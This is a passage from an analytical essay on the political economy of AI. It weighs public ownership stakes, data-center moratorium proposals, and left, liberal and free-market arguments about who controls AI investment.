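Robinson writes that public ownership can "subsidize capital" as easily as it can constrain it. As evidence, he cites stakes the US government has taken in companies he considers part of the AI bloc, including the chipmaker Intel, the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and a missile business belonging to L3Harris. He sees these stakes as signs of state capitalism, in which the state owns or directs firms that still operate for profit.

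The government acquired its roughly 10% stake in Intel in August 2025, earlier than the "early 2026" date Robinson gives. It paid mostly with grants Intel was already due to receive, so taxpayers got shares for money they would otherwise have given away, which reduced the subsidy. But the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake gave it almost no say in what Intel builds.

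MP Materials is a better example of a subsidy. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its stock and guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram, nearly twice the market price, for its main rare earth product for ten years. If the market price is $60, taxpayers cover the other $50, and private shareholders own most of the company that benefits. The government wanted to depend less on Chinese refineries, which is also the purpose of Pax Silica.

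The U.S. government has also gained control without a share of the profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government received a "golden share" that let it veto decisions such as closing plants. A few months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed the decision after the government objected. The government had more influence there than its 10% stake gave it at Intel.

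Robinson also cites an executive order requiring military contractors to put "warfighter capability" first. Under the order, contractors that fall behind could face restrictions on dividends and share buybacks. These restrictions would hurt shareholders, but they are meant to increase weapons production, and workers might gain nothing from them. Robinson writes as if public ownership must either strengthen capital or make it more responsive to workers. A state can also restrain capital for its own purposes, as the Chinese government often does.

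### Who gets the profit and who decides what gets built

A hypothetical AI company makes $10 billion a year and has 100 shares, each with one vote. Its founder owns 60 of them. To give the public half the company, the company would issue it 100 new shares. To give the public a 60% majority, the company would issue it 150.

| Public stake | Public's share of profit | Private owners' share | Founder's votes | Who decides what gets built |
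|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 billion | 60% | The founder |
| 50%, non-voting | $5 billion | $5 billion | 60% | The founder |
| 50%, voting | $5 billion | $5 billion | 30% | Neither side alone, though the public can block |
| 60%, voting | $6 billion | $4 billion | 24% | The public's representatives |

If the government's stake is non-voting, the founder can build whatever she likes. She can also spend the entire $10 billion on new data centers, leaving the public with half of a larger company but no cash. The government still has $5 billion a year of profit to protect when it writes rules for the company. This arrangement best fits Robinson's warning about subsidies.

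With 50% of the votes, the public could stop a proposal but couldn't pass one if all the private shareholders opposed it, because a tied vote fails. Private shareholders rarely all agree, though, and some don't vote, so the public would win most disputes. Its influence over individual data centers would usually be indirect, because shareholders elect the board, which hires the managers who decide where to build.

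With a majority stake, the public's representatives can elect the board and replace the managers. They could cancel a data center or build one where private investors wouldn't. They might also behave much like private owners. Norway's government, for example, owns 67% of Equinor, which continues to drill for oil.

Even majority public ownership might not help a data center's neighbors. If a project makes $200 million a year in profit and adds $250 a year to each of 240,000 households' electricity bills, it costs those households $60 million a year. The public's 60% share of the profit would be $120 million, or about 35 cents for each American. A commission trying to benefit the country as a whole could reasonably approve the project. The moratorium bill would give those households more power than any of these ownership stakes, because it requires that affected communities be able to reject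 a data center.

### Should the left demand a halt?

Holly Buck argues in Jacobin that the moratorium is a strategic mistake for the left. Its supporters want to stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, but she expects a halt to concentrate it further. For example, if demand for computing keeps growing and nobody can add capacity, the companies that already own data centers could charge more without facing new competitors. In *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Buck proposes regulating AI as a utility and creating public jobs for people who lose work to it.

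Aaron Regunberg defends the moratorium in Jacobin as leverage, not an end in itself. A moratorium resembles a strike in that companies that urgently need to build have a reason to bargain with anyone who can stop them.

The disagreement depends partly on how much a halt would hurt the owners. Higher prices for existing computing would offset some of their losses, as the scarcity argument implies. But the companies would still owe money for the leases, chips and power they have already committed to, even if they couldn't use them, so a national halt would probably put real pressure on them. Buck's case is stronger against a local moratorium, because a company can often build in the next county. Her own program would also have to pass Congress, which is ignoring Sanders's.

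The writer Liza Featherstone has called for socialists to lead the fight against data centers. *DSA v Data Centers*, an episode of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) podcast *Class*, describes an attempt to do this in Oregon. Gabriel, a nurses' union representative from DSA's Portland chapter, says residents began the resistance without socialists. His chapter joined by tracing how money from companies such as Google and Amazon reaches local candidates, and by campaigning for a socialist who made data centers an issue in a state primary.

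Gabriel thinks it would be ridiculous to tell construction workers to turn down data center jobs. He would rather ask why those are the steady jobs available when Portland's roads are in terrible condition. This answers the construction unions better than an appeal to solidarity does, but it will persuade few electricians unless somebody pays for the road repairs.

### Are data centers a distraction?

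The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) worry that the focus on data centers helps the AI companies. They argue in Schneier on Security that the companies can tolerate losing many of these fights, since they can overcome local opposition to the projects that matter most. The companies stand to gain more by capturing the value that entire industries now create, including software development and legal services. Schneier and Sanders want opponents to start with data centers but go on to demand state regulation of AI, taxes on AI computation, limits on corporate money in politics, and AI systems under public control.

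Their warning is useful, but attention isn't a fixed quantity. Hundreds of local groups formed because somebody wanted to build a data center nearby, and few of their members would have gone to a meeting about taxing computation. A proposal to build gives them a deadline and a decision they can influence. But a tax charged where people use AI would have a practical advantage, since a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data center to another state.

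*AI First*, a Climate and Community Institute report by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, describes how the federal government supports the AI boom through military contracts, weaker environmental rules and tax policy. By its count, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet alone avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. The report concludes that a government able to help build so much so quickly could do the same for clean energy, housing and public transit. It proposes a national planning authority, a public power company, a public investment authority and a job guarantee, along with slower data center construction and some publicly owned computing.

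The boom shows that governments can act fast, but it is weaker evidence that they could redirect the money, because private investors supplied most of it and expect a return. The $50 billion in avoided taxes is about a seventh of what those three companies and Amazon spent on buildings and equipment that year. Investors wouldn't automatically move the rest into public housing. Yau and colleagues recognize that raising enough capital for social purposes would be extremely difficult, and their main answer is a public investment authority.

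### Liberal and free-market objections to a halt

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts that a pause can give a community time, but argues that the time is wasted unless officials use it to collect information and negotiate. It recommends public reporting, protections for electricity customers and agreements that share a project's benefits with its neighbors. This is a fair criticism of a county that only stops issuing permits, but it applies less to New York, which ordered a study, or to Sanders's bill, which requires quarterly public reports on each AI data center's water, power, noise and wages. The Texas survey suggests that asking companies for information may not be enough.

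Others fear that China would gain. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium on AI development "would be idiocy" because China would move faster, according to The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum*. This objection is weak against a one-year pause in New York but much stronger against a national halt with no end date, which would give Huawei years to catch up in chips. Sanders's export ban would help Huawei further by leaving it customers that Nvidia could no longer supply.

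Depp makes the free-market case in detail, arguing that no official knows which sites have spare power or which cooling system will work best, but that prices give developers a reason to find out. When electricity is expensive, one company may pay for a new power plant and another may build elsewhere. A moratorium stops this process without adding any power to the grid. Depp would instead make data centers pay the costs they create, and require deposits that developers lose if they reserve power for projects they don't build. Utilities introduced at least 38 special rate plans for very large customers between 2018 and early 2026, most of them since the start of 2025.

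Much of this is persuasive, and deposits would probably deal with the Texas queue better than a freeze. But prices encourage developers to reduce only the costs they have to pay, so a company that doesn't pay for noise or carbon emissions has little reason to limit them. Depp also acknowledges that utilities may try to shift risks onto households. The new rate plans spread during the same period as the opposition, so the threat of being blocked may have helped persuade companies and regulators to accept them, although the rapid growth in demand is another obvious explanation.

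The American Action Forum objects to Sanders's ownership plan on different grounds. It warns that a single commission with representatives on every AI company's board could discourage the companies from competing and lead them to seek political favor instead. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competition, but the ban would be hard to enforce when all its representatives had the same instructions. Many socialists would welcome some coordination, for example to avoid building more data centers than anyone needs. The danger of favoritism is harder for them to dismiss, since a president hostile to unions would also get to nominate commissioners.

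### Which policies follow from the class analysis?

Different parts of Robinson's analysis point toward different policies, and he doesn't choose between them. He writes that the effect of public ownership will depend on how "mounting class and popular struggles play out", which is reasonable but gives organizers little guidance.

Someone who starts from dispossession, meaning the shifting of costs onto households, would want communities to have the right to refuse data centers and electricity rates that make data centers cover their own costs. Depp supports such rates without accepting anything in Marx, and a person can support a moratorium just to protect a river. Neither policy requires a class analysis, though such an analysis may help explain why companies resist them.

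Control over investment is closer to what Marxists mean by class power. On that view, only voting control would matter, and a 5% stake or a non-voting 50% stake would change little. But Robinson also argues that states already depend on the owners of AI. If he is right, the president and senators who choose the commissioners also depend on those owners, and the commission would probably approve most data centers. In that case, public ownership would restrain capital only after workers had gained power over the state by other means.

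Sanders's fund would give households about $350 billion a year, roughly 1% of the American economy, if it had the cash. Households could then buy more of what companies produce, which would ease the overaccumulation that Robinson thinks capitalism can't escape. A moratorium would worsen the problem by closing the main outlet for surplus capital. A Marxist might therefore prefer the fund to stabilize capitalism, or the moratorium to bring on a crisis, although workers would be among the first to suffer in a recession.

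The theory of a transnational class also makes a national moratorium look inadequate, since the owners can invest elsewhere. Sanders's export ban could work only to the extent that those owners need American chips. In that respect, his bill fits Robinson's view less well than Panitch and Gindin's, which is that global capital still relies on the American state.

What to offer the electricians remains unresolved. The moratorium would take work from them now in return for a promise of union jobs later, and the fund would give each of them about $1,000 a year, less than the overtime pay from one 58-hour week in the earlier example. The job guarantee and public construction that Yau and colleagues propose would do more to give electricians and a data center's neighbors a common interest, but would need far more public money than anyone in Congress has offered.
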